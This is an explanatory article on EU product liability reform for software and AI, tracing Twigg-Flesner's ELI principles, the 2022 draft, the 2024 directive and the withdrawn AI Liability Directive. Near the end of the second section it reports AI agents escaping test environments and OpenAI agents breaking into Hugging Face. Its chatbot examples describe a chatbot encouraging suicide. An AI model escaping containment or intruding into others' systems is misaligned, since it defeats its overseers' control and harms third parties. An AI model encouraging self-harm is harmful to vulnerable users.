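# Christian Twigg-Flesner on the revised EU Product Liability Directive and AI liability

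## Product liability law and Twigg-Flesner's 2021 principles for reform

Christian Twigg-Flesner is professor of contract and consumer law at the University of Warwick and works on how European law should treat products that contain software or consist entirely of it. In January 2021, Twigg-Flesner set out ten principles for updating the EU's product liability rules in a paper for the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body of European lawyers that drafts and comments on legislation. The ELI later built on that paper. Twigg-Flesner was one of seven lawyers who answered a European Commission consultation on liability in January 2022. The same seven then wrote the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), a complete model law that the ELI's council approved in July 2022, before the Commission published its own proposal.

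### The 1985 directive

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone or damages their belongings. The EU's common rules come from Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive). Its first draft dates from 1976, and it stayed almost unchanged for decades after adoption. The one amendment, in 1999, extended it to primary farm produce after the BSE crisis in cattle.

The directive made producers strictly liable, so they owe compensation for harm from a defective product even if nobody shows that they were careless. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to point to somebody's conduct, such as a skipped inspection, and persuade a court that it fell below a reasonable standard of care.

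Under strict liability, the claimant still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. According to *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* (2021), these burdens turn the directive into negligence law in practice. That overstates the rule. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, which Twigg-Flesner co-wrote, pointed out that a victim need not show what inside the product went wrong, or at which stage of design or manufacture. If a lawn mower cuts off part of its user's body, the failure is plain. The criticism is stronger where it is hard to say what safe performance would look like, and Koch and colleagues conceded that an AI algorithm may be such a case.

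A product was defective if it lacked the safety that "a person is entitled to expect". The test was objective, so it did not depend on the victim's own expectations. Courts had to consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, its reasonably expected uses, and when the producer put it into circulation (roughly, released it into the chain of distribution).

That moment fixed the safety standard. A court judged the product by what people could expect on that date, so a better model launched later did not make the old one defective. That moment also ended the producer's responsibility for new defects, because a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose afterwards. Bernhard Koch, a professor of civil and comparative law at the University of Innsbruck, explained in the European Law Institute's *Newsletter* (2021) that the drafters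 assumed a manufacturer controls a product only until it goes into circulation.

The same date governed the development risk defence, the most disputed in the directive. A producer was not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The usual example is a medicine with a side effect that no test could then detect. The defence fits poorly with strict liability because it leaves victims uncompensated for harm from unknown hazards and reintroduces the question of what the producer could have known.

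Victims could claim against the maker of the finished product, makers of its components and raw materials, firms that sold it under their own brand, and importers into the EU. A victim who could not identify any of these could claim against other suppliers. Each defendant was liable for the whole loss and had to seek a contribution from the others under national law. Victims could recover only for death, personal injury, and damage to other property in private use, subject to a €500 threshold. Claims expired ten years after the product was put into circulation.

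Koch and colleagues recalled that victims in most member states largely ignored the directive in its first decades because national law already offered them other routes to compensation.

### A phone that changes after sale

Koch's newsletter article used the example of a smartphone that catches fire. Suppose the maker sold the phone in 2019 with its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) already installed, and sent a new version over the air in 2021. A week later, the phone catches fire, burns its owner's hand, scorches a table and destroys the only copies of family photographs.

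It is unclear whether the update is a product under the directive, which applied to "movables" and electricity. German law defines things as corporeal, which excludes pure data. Austria's civil code defines things more broadly, but the Austrian legislature added "corporeal" when it wrote the directive into national law. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament in 1988 that the directive covered software, but as Koch observed in the European Law Institute's newsletter, software then reached buyers only on physical media. The phone's owner would therefore do better to argue that the phone itself was defective, though the maker could reply that a flaw that arrived over the air two years after the sale has nothing to do with the physical object.

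The timing rules make things worse. A flaw introduced by the update did not exist in 2019, so the directive's wording gives the maker a defence even though its own engineers wrote the update. A court would judge the phone by the expectations of 2019. The development risk defence, read literally, also depends on what was known in 2019, so a hazard that engineers first understood in 2020 would still count as undiscoverable.

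The owner must also prove that a defect in the phone caused the fire. Koch listed several possible causes: a bad battery, firmware that was flawed from the start, firmware that became flawed after an update, or a third-party app that kept overworking the processor. The owner does not have to identify which part of the phone was defective, since a defect anywhere in the finished phone is enough. But if the app caused the fire, there may have been nothing wrong with the phone. A claim against the firmware's developer was also uncertain, and Koch and colleagues treated it as an open question whether a software developer counted as the manufacturer of a component.

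Even a successful claim would not cover all of the owner's losses. The owner recovers for the burned hand, but would have to claim for the phone itself against the seller under the contract of sale. The photographs are not an "item of property" in any ordinary sense. Compensation for the table depends on the country. Some member states treat the €500 figure as a minimum, above which the whole loss is recoverable, and others treat it as a deductible. Damage of €700 would therefore bring the owner €700 in one state and €200 in another.

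### The ten principles

Twigg-Flesner's answer to these problems, the European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age* (2021), was the first of the ELI's Innovation Papers, a series for short, possibly tentative proposals that need not rest on comprehensive research. Its ambition was similarly modest, and Twigg-Flesner remarked that digital technology often calls for "some adjustments to existing legislation". A year later, Koch and colleagues restated and reaffirmed the ten principles, which are Twigg-Flesner's alone, and added much detail, which is the work of all seven co-authors.

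The first three principles concern the shape of the regime. An injured person should keep a clear and straightforward way to claim compensation (Principle 1). The law should balance protection of individuals against room for innovation (Principle 2), because too much liability could deter firms from developing and using digital technology, while too little could lose them consumers' trust. The rules should also fit with related law (Principle 3), especially EU legislation on product safety and consumer sales. In 2021 these bodies of law did not share definitions, and a product could be "safe" under one and "defective" under another, with no rule connecting the two terms.

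In Principle 4, on the definition of a product, Twigg-Flesner proposed covering goods with digital elements, as well as digital content and certain digital services that businesses supply as products in their own right. The test for the first group, borrowed from the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods, is whether the item needs the digital part to perform its functions. The firmware on the burning phone easily meets this test. So does an app that a smart watch needs to work, even if the buyer has to download it onto a separate phone. Koch and colleagues concluded from this that the watch's maker should be liable to the victim for a flaw in such an app, including one from a third party, and then recover the money from the developer. They also read the 2021 paper as support for extending the directive to harm from AI, which covering software would achieve without a separate category for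 AI.

Principle 5 would extend liability to reflect the range of firms that now take part in supplying a product. The paper did not settle which firms these should be. The seven authors later proposed including businesses that refurbish used goods, suppliers of the updates on which a product's safety depends, and, in some cases, online marketplaces.

In Principle 6, Twigg-Flesner wanted the definition of defect to reflect the distinctive features of digital products. These products need regular updates to fix faults and close security holes, so their safety cannot be settled at a single date, and the producer's responsibility can continue well after the first sale. The rule that a later and better product does not make an earlier one defective also becomes hard to apply when the "later product" is a patch for the same phone. Twigg-Flesner took no position on the much older debate over whether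 to replace the test of what people may expect with a "risk-utility" test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits.

Principle 7 would revise the notion of damage. The newsletter's summary cautiously words this as "to consider including" damage to digital elements and data, although Koch, in the same issue, read the principle as an endorsement. The main difficulty is valuing lost data. If the phone's owner has a backup, the loss is the trouble of restoring it. If the only copy is gone, most of the loss is sentimental, and Koch and colleagues would leave compensation for that to national law, so the owner might win on the photographs in principle but receive very little.

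Twigg-Flesner's most concrete proposals concerned the burden of proof (Principle 8). One dealt with systems of connected devices from different producers, such as a smart home, where a victim can hardly tell which device failed. Twigg-Flesner argued that it should be enough to show that the combination caused the damage "and was therefore defective", and adopted the idea of a "commercial and technological unit" from a 2019 report by the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies. Whether the producers market the parts together, how far the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is all help to identify such a unit. Everyone who supplied a part of the unit could then be liable for the whole loss.

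Taken literally, the word "therefore" in the 2021 formula would combine two of the claimant's three tasks into one. But a kitchen knife can cause injuries without being defective, and so might a smart home that works exactly as it should. The legislative wording that Koch and colleagues offered in 2022 is narrower, since the injured person would still have to prove that the unit "was defective and caused damage". They also limited the rule to producers who have contracts with one another. That would probably help the buyer of a heating system whose thermostat and app come from business partners, but it would help less for the owner of the burning phone, who had picked an app from an unconnected developer.

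A second proposal under the same heading concerns external data. Many devices act on information that someone else supplies, and bad information can make a sound device malfunction. Twigg-Flesner would require the producer to prove that external data, and not the product, led to the harm, so the victim would not have to rule this out. The seven authors turned this into a new defence, available only if nobody could reasonably have expected the product to filter out or overcome the faulty data.

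Principle 9 covers the defences already in the directive. The most important change is to the defence that the defect did not exist when the product was put into circulation. In Koch and colleagues' version, a manufacturer who supplies updates should escape liability only by proving that the defect was absent both at first circulation and at the latest update. Twigg-Flesner did not call for abolishing the development risk defence. In a passage quoted in the European Law Institute's 2022 draft, he wrote that if the defence were to stay, legislators should reconsider its scope for digital products and AI and change its focus on the moment of circulation.

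Principle 10 covers recourse, the right of a defendant who has paid the victim to recover the money from whoever was really responsible. The 1985 directive left this to national law, and Twigg-Flesner noted that differing time limits could defeat such claims. He called for a clear and consistent system across the EU, with the cost shared proportionally where nobody can trace the fault to one party. This principle would benefit businesses rather than victims, but it also supports the rest of the scheme, because making a phone maker pay for a supplier's defective software is easier to defend if the phone maker can get the money back.

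### Replies in 2021

Koch welcomed the paper but disputed one of its premises. In the European Law Institute's newsletter, Koch argued that the Commission's 1988 answer, whatever its limits, made it safe to assume that the directive already covered physical goods with software inside, "even though the Innovation Paper seems to question that". Koch's reading prevailed within the ELI. The 2022 response, which Koch and Twigg-Flesner both signed, describes the coverage of such goods as a common assumption. Koch agreed with Twigg-Flesner that pure data should be included, calling this the more convincing choice, though perhaps not the easier one.

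Koch also proposed a more exact remedy for the timing problem. The law should look to the moment when the producer last affected the product, and courts should presume, unless the producer proves otherwise, that the defect came from either the product's original state or a later update. This would greatly help the phone's owner, who would no longer need to show which version of the firmware was at fault. Koch also criticised two parts of the directive that have nothing to do with software, the €500 threshold and the ten-year cut-off. Koch thought the cut-off was untenable after the European Court of Human Rights found in *Howald Moor* that a period of that length was too short for injuries that stay hidden for years. Time limits are not among the ten subjects of the 2021 paper.

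At the European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive* on 23 February 2021, Piotr Machnikowski, a professor at the University of Wrocław, raised a more basic doubt. He accepted strict liability for defective products in principle but questioned whether it suits intangible goods. If the case for strict liability rests on the producer's control, software looks like a strong candidate, because its developer often keeps control long after the sale. Koch and colleagues, including Machnikowski, argued in January 2022 that it would be inconsistent to recognise software as a component of a phone but not as a product when someone downloads it separately, because the same flawed code would create liability in only one case.

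BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, thought the principles a useful building block but wanted to go much further. *Product liability 2.0* (2020), a BEUC position paper published eight months before Twigg-Flesner's, had already called for reversing the burden of proof and no longer tying "defect" to safety expectations alone. Monique Goyens, BEUC's director general, repeated the first demand in the European Law Institute's newsletter, arguing that an injured person should only have to prove damage "resulting from a product". If a phone burned its owner's hand, for example, the owner would have to prove that the phone caused the burn, and the maker would have to prove that the phone was not defective. Goyens also wanted to end the development risk defence and to compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or from damage to property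 or data. In response to fears about the effect on industry, Goyens said that the flood of claims and soaring insurance premiums predicted in the 1980s had not occurred.

That record is weaker support than it looks, because the 1985 directive left the burden of proof with the victim, so the record is little evidence of what would happen if the burden shifted. Koch, Twigg-Flesner and five co-authors gave their own reasons for caution in their response. Where the facts are hard to establish, the producer may be no better able to disprove a defect or a causal link than the victim is to prove it, so shifting the burden often decides the case. It also favours some victims over others with similar injuries from other causes. They would first try milder tools, such as requiring the defendant to hand over log files, with a presumption in the victim's favour if the defendant doesn't. The argument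 against shifting the burden is strongest for ordinary goods. For a phone or an AI system whose maker holds nearly all the technical information, they accepted that superior insight into the facts could justify a shift.

Mark Beamish, a legal and policy officer at the Commission, said at the webinar that it had not yet decided whether to revise the directive, though he personally thought there was some case for updating it. The Commission opened its public consultation that autumn.

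## The 2022 proposals, the 2024 directive and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In autumn 2021, the Commission consulted on how to reform the 1985 directive, the subject of Twigg-Flesner's ten principles, and on whether harm from AI needed further rules outside product liability. Twigg-Flesner and six co-authors, led by Koch, responded to both parts of the consultation in January 2022.

### The January 2022 response

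Koch and colleagues would extend strict liability beyond installed programs to providers of software as a service, which users access over a network. Such a provider does much the same work as a developer who sells a program and keeps updating it, and users expect the same safety from both.

They would not extend product liability to raw data. If a navigation device misleads a driver because its map is wrong, neither the device's maker nor the map's supplier would be liable for the map under product liability. They reasoned that such data is usually supplied under a contract, which gives at least some of the people harmed another way to claim. That reasoning is weaker for a pedestrian hit by the misdirected car, who usually has no contract with anyone involved.

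Even with AI included as software, product liability would not cover some harm. Someone who loses money through an AI system's bad advice suffers pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover. An applicant rejected by biased recruitment software may have a claim for the lost chance in some member states but not in others. Koch and colleagues considered three ways of dealing with the harm that product liability does not cover.

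The harshest option was strict liability for dangerous things. Some countries already impose this on the keepers of cars, who must pay when their car is involved in an accident, even if nothing was wrong with it. The authors would reserve it for AI that is dangerous whenever someone uses it. They doubted that a "high-risk" label under the AI Act, the EU's AI safety law, which was then still a draft, would be enough to justify it.

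They were more favourable to a presumption of carelessness, which they compared to the law on animals. A dog may bite because its keeper made a mistake during years of training, and the victim can rarely identify the mistake. Many European legal systems therefore presume that the keeper was careless and let the keeper prove otherwise. Applied to AI, this presumption would require a designer or producer to show that it had taken every precaution one could reasonably expect at the time. The standard would rise as the technology improved, and firms would have a reason to build systems whose workings they can explain. But they wanted courts to use the presumption only under certain conditions, such as when proving carelessness would be disproportionately difficult and expensive.

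The third option was to extend to machines the rules that make a business liable for its human assistants. A business that would be liable for an assistant's mistake should not escape liability by giving the job to a machine. A court would compare the machine with a competent human until machines became better than humans at preventing harm, and then with comparable machines on the market. Koch and colleagues took this idea from the Commission's 2019 expert group.

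They recommended no single regime for AI as such, because its uses and risks vary too much. They also asked why someone injured by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone injured by an ordinary one. They said there might be good reasons for the difference, but lawmakers would have to give them.

A short passage on product safety law mattered most for what followed. If a product that was safe when sold later becomes dangerous, EU law requires its producer to notice and act, by recalling it if necessary. Whether someone injured by the producer's inaction can claim compensation depends on national law. Some courts treat the failure as negligence, while others impose liability directly for breaching a protective rule. The authors suggested that the EU consider harmonising these national rules.

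### The 2022 ELI Draft

One of the seven, Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law at the University of Vienna, had already written a tentative text for a complete new directive, but the group had no time to discuss it before the consultation closed. They returned to it in the spring. The acknowledgements in the European Law Institute's published draft list Wendehorst as chair, Koch and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti as the reporters who led the work, and Twigg-Flesner among four "other members". They do not credit individual articles to particular members, so no provision can be attributed to Twigg-Flesner alone. The advisers included representatives of consumers, insurers and personal injury lawyers. The team described the draft as "very tentative" and offered it as a toolbox for legislators.

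The draft has 22 articles in five chapters. Chapter I sets out the scope and definitions, Chapter II covers strict liability for defective products, and Chapter III covers liability for breaking safety law. Chapter IV contains rules common to both kinds of claim, such as time limits and recourse, and Chapter V contains the closing formalities. Member states could not adopt stricter or looser rules unless the draft allowed them to.

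Much of Chapter II turns the 2021 principles and the January response into legal wording. The team centred the rules on updates on the "authorised update", one that the producer supplies or consents to. If someone else issues an update without the producer's consent, that person becomes the producer of a separate digital product and is solely liable for it. The original producer kept several defences. To use the one for defects that arise after sale, it would have to show that the defect was absent when the product went on the market, did not come from an authorised update, and did not result from its failure to supply an update that safety law required. The maker of the burning phone, already liable for a bad patch under the January wording, would now also be liable for failing to send a required one.

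Under the draft, victims would still have to prove the defect and the causal link, but member states would have to keep that task from becoming too onerous, by whatever procedural means they chose. The burden would move to the defendant in two situations. The first was where the law required the product to keep logs and the logs were missing or the defendant withheld them. The second was where the product did not comply with a safety rule and the harm was of the kind that the rule exists to prevent. The January response had called for caution in shifting the burden, and the draft limited the shift to cases where the product or the defendant had failed to meet a legal requirement.

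The team also widened the range of harm to include damaged files, leaked data and property used for work, and dropped the €500 threshold. Claims for death and injury would no longer expire after a fixed number of years from the product's sale. For other harm, the ten-year limit would run from the latest of the sale, the last authorised update, or the day a legally required update was due. If the defect came from machine learning, the producer could not rely on the ten-year limit unless it proved that the defect was not attributable to the product as sold or updated.

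### Chapter III and breaches of safety law

Liability under Chapter II requires only that a defective product caused the harm. Chapter III concerns what a firm did or failed to do. It covers duties under product safety law and market surveillance law, the rules by which national authorities check goods on sale and order firms to fix or withdraw them.

A victim would have to prove three things:

- a defective product caused the damage;
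- one specific purpose of the duty was to prevent harm of that type;
- the breach increased the particular risk that then materialised.

The firm would have to prove that it had complied, and the victim would not have to prove the breach itself, because the firm, unlike the victim, holds the records of its monitoring. A firm that had broken its duty could still avoid paying by showing that the harm would have happened anyway, or that an obstacle beyond its control had prevented it from complying. The chapter's text never mentions fault, though the team acknowledged that this last defence brings the liability close to fault-based liability.

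The European Law Institute's commentary illustrates the limits with an electric scooter. The maker recalls it because the speed control is faulty, but a shop keeps selling it. A customer who buys one after the recall and crashes at excessive speed can claim against the shop. If the battery catches fire instead, the shop is not liable, because the recall did not concern the battery. Breaching some duties would never support a claim. For example, a product must carry its maker's address mainly so that the authorities can find the maker, and omitting it does not make injury more likely in the relevant sense.

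Chapter III would matter most where a strict liability claim would fail. A producer can defend a strict liability claim by showing that the defect resulted from following mandatory rules. If the danger later became public and the producer did nothing, Chapter III would still give the victim a claim. It would also apply to firms that did not make the product, such as an online marketplace that ignores an official order to remove a dangerous item. It would cover pure economic loss too, for instance when thieves use a security gap in software to steal cryptocurrency, provided that the neglected duty was specifically meant to prevent such losses.

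The team listed the draft AI Act among the laws whose breach would count. Critics had complained that the act contained no rules on liability, and the team presented Chapter III as the "missing link". The chapter would have filled only part of that gap, because it applies to firms with duties in making or supplying products. A bank or employer that misuses a sound AI system would fall outside it. The annex naming the relevant laws was also still a placeholder, so the chapter's reach would have depended on how legislators filled it in.

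### The Commission's two proposals

The Commission chose a different design, publishing two proposals on 28 September 2022, less than three months after the ELI's council approved the draft. One proposal covered strict liability for products, and the other covered fault-based claims involving AI.

The first, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022), followed a 2018 evaluation. The Commission had found the 1985 directive effective overall, but unclear about software, hard for victims to use in complex cases, and too restrictive about which claims they could bring. The proposal would treat AI systems as products. Software providers would be liable alongside hardware manufacturers, as would providers of digital services that affect how a product works, such as navigation in a self-driving car. Manufacturers would remain liable for changes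 they made after sale through updates or machine learning.

All this is close to the ELI's Chapter II. The Commission was more restrained about which losses to cover. It left out property used exclusively for work and kept a ten-year cut-off, with a longer period for injuries that take time to appear. It also left recourse between businesses to national law, although Twigg-Flesner had wanted to change this in Principle 10.

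The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims in which national law requires the victim to prove fault. It would have kept those national rules but made the claims easier to prove. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce an output.

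Suppose a developer trains a recruitment system on carelessly chosen data, and the system rejects a qualified applicant. The applicant may be able to prove the carelessness and the rejection, but would struggle to show that the bad data led to this particular rejection. Under that presumption, the court would have assumed the connection unless the developer disproved it. The applicant would still have needed to show that the rejection caused a loss that national law compensates.

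Chapter III of the ELI's single text would have created a new claim with the same conditions in every member state. The AI Liability Directive, the second of the Commission's two proposals, would have made existing national claims easier to prove but kept the differences between them. Chapter III applied to any technology, whereas the AI Liability Directive applied only to AI. However, the directive could have helped victims claim against people who use AI as well as those who make or supply it, and for any kind of loss that national law recognises. A victim of a badly supervised AI system in a bank might have gained more from the Commission's approach, while only the ELI's might have helped a victim of an ignored scooter recall.

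The other six members of the project team reconvened without Twigg-Flesner to write the European Law Institute's response to these proposals, *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023). They judged the product proposal a "solid foundation" that needed improvement, and preferred a technology-neutral rule within it over separate provisions for AI.

They gave an example of how their preferred rule would work. An AI credit-scoring system turns down creditworthy customers unusually often, and almost a third of the bank employees who should oversee it do not understand its limitations. If the producer fails to correct this, as the AI Act would require it to do, a customer who loses money could claim from the producer. The example does not fit easily with the ELI's own wording, because Chapter III requires a defective product, and a product is defective if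 it lacks the safety that people may expect. A wrongly refused loan is not a safety failure in the ordinary sense, so the customer would have to persuade a court that breaching the AI Act's requirements was enough to make the software defective.

### Adoption and withdrawal

The EU adopted the product liability directive on 23 October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, so courts will apply both for years.

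The AI Liability Directive did not get that far. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and published the formal notice later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, connects the withdrawal with the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke for the Commission in a parliamentary debate in October 2026, instead blamed the member states. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, he said that the Commission had supported the directive but that governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Both accounts may be true, since a proposal with little support among governments is easy to drop in a simplification campaign.

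Twigg-Flesner rejoined the other six for the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*, published on 22 June 2026. Koch, Wendehorst and Piotr Machnikowski were its main authors, and Twigg-Flesner was one of four further authors. The seven wrote that the ELI's earlier work had visibly influenced both the Commission's proposal and the final directive. They are judging their own influence, but the treatment of software and updates supports their claim. They also noted that the EU has no harmonised scheme of liability for negligently causing personal injury, and that the legislators did not take up Chapter III.

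Negligence claims therefore remain a matter for each country's law. Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors pointed out that a victim might base such a claim on a breach of the AI Act or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Chapter III would have made essentially this kind of claim uniform. Its conditions, and the help a victim gets with proof, now depend on which country's law applies.

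### The dispute over a gap

Gerhard Wagner, a German professor of private law, welcomed the product liability proposal when it appeared but doubted that a second directive, about fault, was needed at that stage of the technology. There is a good case for that view, because a second directive would add little for someone physically injured by a defective AI system. Once AI counts as a product, that person can usually sue its maker without proving fault, and the 2024 directive has its own rules to help with proof.

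Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, takes the opposite view. He appeared on the podcast that Jahangir (2026) introduced in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* as an examination of the gaps left by the withdrawal. According to Soares, Benifei argued that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation, particularly when a system makes decisions autonomously.

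The disagreement reached the full Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI with a phone charger, saying that everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if one explodes at home. According to Stanciuc, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari countered that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and accused the left of living on a different planet. Síkela cited both the AI Act and the revised product liability directive.

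The split did not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, called in the same debate for an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements.

Neither side's main argument addresses the central problem. The 2024 directive already covers van Sparrentak's example of the charger, and it treats a defective AI system that burns down a house the same way. Kokalari's reply does not answer Benifei's objection, because fines for breaking the rules do not compensate the person harmed. Síkela's mention of the product liability directive is the better answer, but only for the kinds of harm that directive covers. A gap remains for purely financial loss, much discrimination, and harm caused by someone who uses a sound system badly. The gap is smaller in countries whose law already presumes fault or readily compensates financial loss.

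Van Sparrentak also wants a new liability act to cover the testing and development of AI, after incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments. Stanciuc, citing Politico, added that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

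Such incidents are hard to bring under product liability law. Under the European Law Institute's draft, strict liability begins only when a producer makes a product available on the market, and the commentary expressly excludes products meant only for a confined setting such as a medical trial. The Commission's proposal also covered a product's first commercial use in the EU, even if its maker never sold it. It is doubtful whether an internal test would count, and a test run outside the EU would not. If an escaped agent damaged a company's systems, the company would probably have to sue for negligence under national law and prove what went wrong inside someone else's laboratory.

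## When software or a chatbot counts as a product

Twigg-Flesner and his six co-authors took the subject of their 2026 paper from lawsuits in the United States. The European Law Institute had asked the group to reconvene and supplement its 2022 draft. The paper does not credit passages to individuals, so its views belong to all seven.

American claimants have filed thousands of suits against social media and chatbot providers, arguing among other things that these services are defectively designed products. In *K.G.M. v Meta*, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. The claimant is a young woman who says she became addicted to the platforms as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. A judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction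 Verdict*. Meta is appealing, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that the chatbot ChatGPT coached him into it. More suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight by state attorneys general on one day in October.

The seven authors expect similar claims to reach European courts. An American court may first have to decide whether an app can be a product, because an influential summary of US product liability law defines products as tangible property. A European court applying the 2024 directive will use a definition of products that includes software.

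### What the 2024 directive settles and leaves open

Article 4 of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) defines a product as any movable and expressly includes software. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list AI systems as an example of software. They also treat software as a product however it is supplied, whether it is stored on a laptop or runs on a remote server.

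A free chatbot also counts if its supplier is acting in the course of business, and taking users' personal data in return for access normally meets that condition. The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such code into its own product is liable for defects in the code.

The directive does not apply to services as such. It makes an exception for a "related service", a digital service without which a product could not perform one or more of its functions. Examples in the recitals include live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. A related service is a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer supplies it or consents to someone else supplying it. Leaving a technical interface open or recommending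 a brand is not consent. The traffic data example goes further than the January 2022 proposal by Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors, which would have excluded a navigation device's faulty map from product liability.

There is no need to classify a component as software or a service. If a fridge gets too warm and the food makes someone ill, the fridge's maker can be liable whether the component at fault is software or a service. For a standalone offering, the directive applies only if the offering is a product, which includes software as a service but not a genuine service.

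No EU law defines the difference between software products and services. According to the European Law Institute, the directive's drafters deliberately left "software" undefined. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. Online banking and hotel booking also run on code, so that definition cannot be used to separate products from services.

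The law firm Freshfields identifies a digital service by its continuous or regular transmission of data. As a general test, this would favour treating a chatbot as a service, because every exchange with it sends data to a server and back. But most use of software as a service also involves sending data this way, and the directive expressly covers such software.

The revised directive does not apply to earlier products, including chatbots that are already online. However, a substantially modified product counts as newly released under the directive, even if the modification is a software update. A provider that replaces the model behind an old chatbot may therefore bring it under the new rules, for instance if the change creates a new hazard and alters the chatbot's performance in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

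### Who is using the software?

To separate products from services, Twigg-Flesner and his co-authors start from the reason for strict product liability. A manufacturer releases a thing that somebody else uses later, so the manufacturer can normally remove defects before anyone is exposed to them. The authors concede that this gap between release and use is harder to find in software that changes through updates and runs on its maker's servers. Until the Court of Justice rules, they tentatively suggest asking who primarily uses the software. It is a product if a provider releases it for others to use, but the provider is supplying a service if it uses the software to do something for others, as a tax adviser uses a calculator.

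The European Law Institute proposes four criteria for identifying the user:

1. **Who chooses this software for the task?** Someone who asks a chatbot to find a good restaurant has chosen the chatbot. If they consult a restaurant guide that runs a chatbot in the background, the guide's operator has chosen it.
2. **Who decides when and how often it runs?** A bank that can run a credit-scoring system at any hour looks like its user. If the bank has to send its customers' details to another company and wait for that company's service hours, the other company does.
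3. **Who enters the prompts, commands or other data?** In the first version of the credit-scoring example this is also the bank.
4. **Who is the first to check the output?** People with a navigation app judge for themselves whether the route makes sense. At a railway's service desk, passengers expect the employee to have checked the connection.

The main comparison is between a private car and a taxi. The owner of a car chooses it, starts the engine, steers and is the first to see whether it has arrived. In a taxi, the company and its driver do these things. The same distinction applies to self-driving cars. If a self-driving car injures its owner and a bystander, the car is a product and both can claim against the manufacturer. If a fleet operator buys the same car and carries passengers in it, the car is still a product for the purposes of the manufacturer's liability, but the operator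 is providing a service. An injured passenger can therefore sue the manufacturer under strict liability, but would need another legal basis, such as negligence or contract, to sue the operator.

The same reasoning applies to two medical systems. In one example, a hospital uses an AI system to look for cancer. The system wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as healthy, and the patient dies after delayed treatment. In the other, a woman uploads a picture of her skin to a melanoma app, which wrongly indicates no cause for concern. The developer has supplied a product in both cases. The hospital is the user of the first system and provides a service by interpreting the result, whereas the woman uses the app herself, without a professional to interpret the result.

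The example closest to *Raine* is a companion chatbot. A lonely person asks it for advice, it strongly suggests suicide, and the person survives an attempt with severe injuries. The authors regard this chatbot as clearly a product. The user picked it, opened it and typed the messages, so the first three criteria support this view. The fourth supports it less clearly, because a person in a crisis is badly placed to assess the reply. But it would be perverse to count that against the claimant, and nobody at the provider normally reads a reply before it appears. National courts would decide separately whether the chatbot is defective.

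### Three routes to liability

The companion chatbot illustrates the most direct route to liability. The chatbot is itself software, its provider has made it available to users, and the provider is liable as its manufacturer if it is defective and causes harm that the directive covers.

Social media fits this route less well. A user decides to open the app, but the platform chooses the software that selects and orders the posts, and supplies much of the data on which it runs. The European Law Institute accepts that content moderation, as part of a broader set of platform functions, may be a service. A European counterpart to *Raine* would therefore start from firmer ground than a counterpart to *K.G.M.*

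For such cases, the authors turn to the software that a provider uses in the background. They model their argument on *Veedfald* (2001), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Communities on a failed kidney transplant in Denmark. Surgeons had removed a kidney from Henning Veedfald's brother, and staff flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for transplantation. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. Another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the same local authority owned both hospitals.

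The authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, since the fluid had not left its sphere of control. The judges rejected this because a patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to receive treatment, so it could not matter whether the hospital made the fluid or bought it from someone else. They also rejected the argument that the directive could not apply to a hospital providing a service, since the defect was in a product used during the service and not in the service itself.

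This result follows from the definitions in the 2024 directive. A manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use, and "putting into service" covers a product's first commercial use if nobody has previously placed it on the market. A carmaker that runs its own driverless taxis without selling them would clearly be covered. In the paper's own example, a platform's moderation system fills a user's feed with only negative posts, and the user becomes depressed and attempts suicide. Even if running the platform is a service, the company may be liable as the manufacturer of the moderation system it developed.

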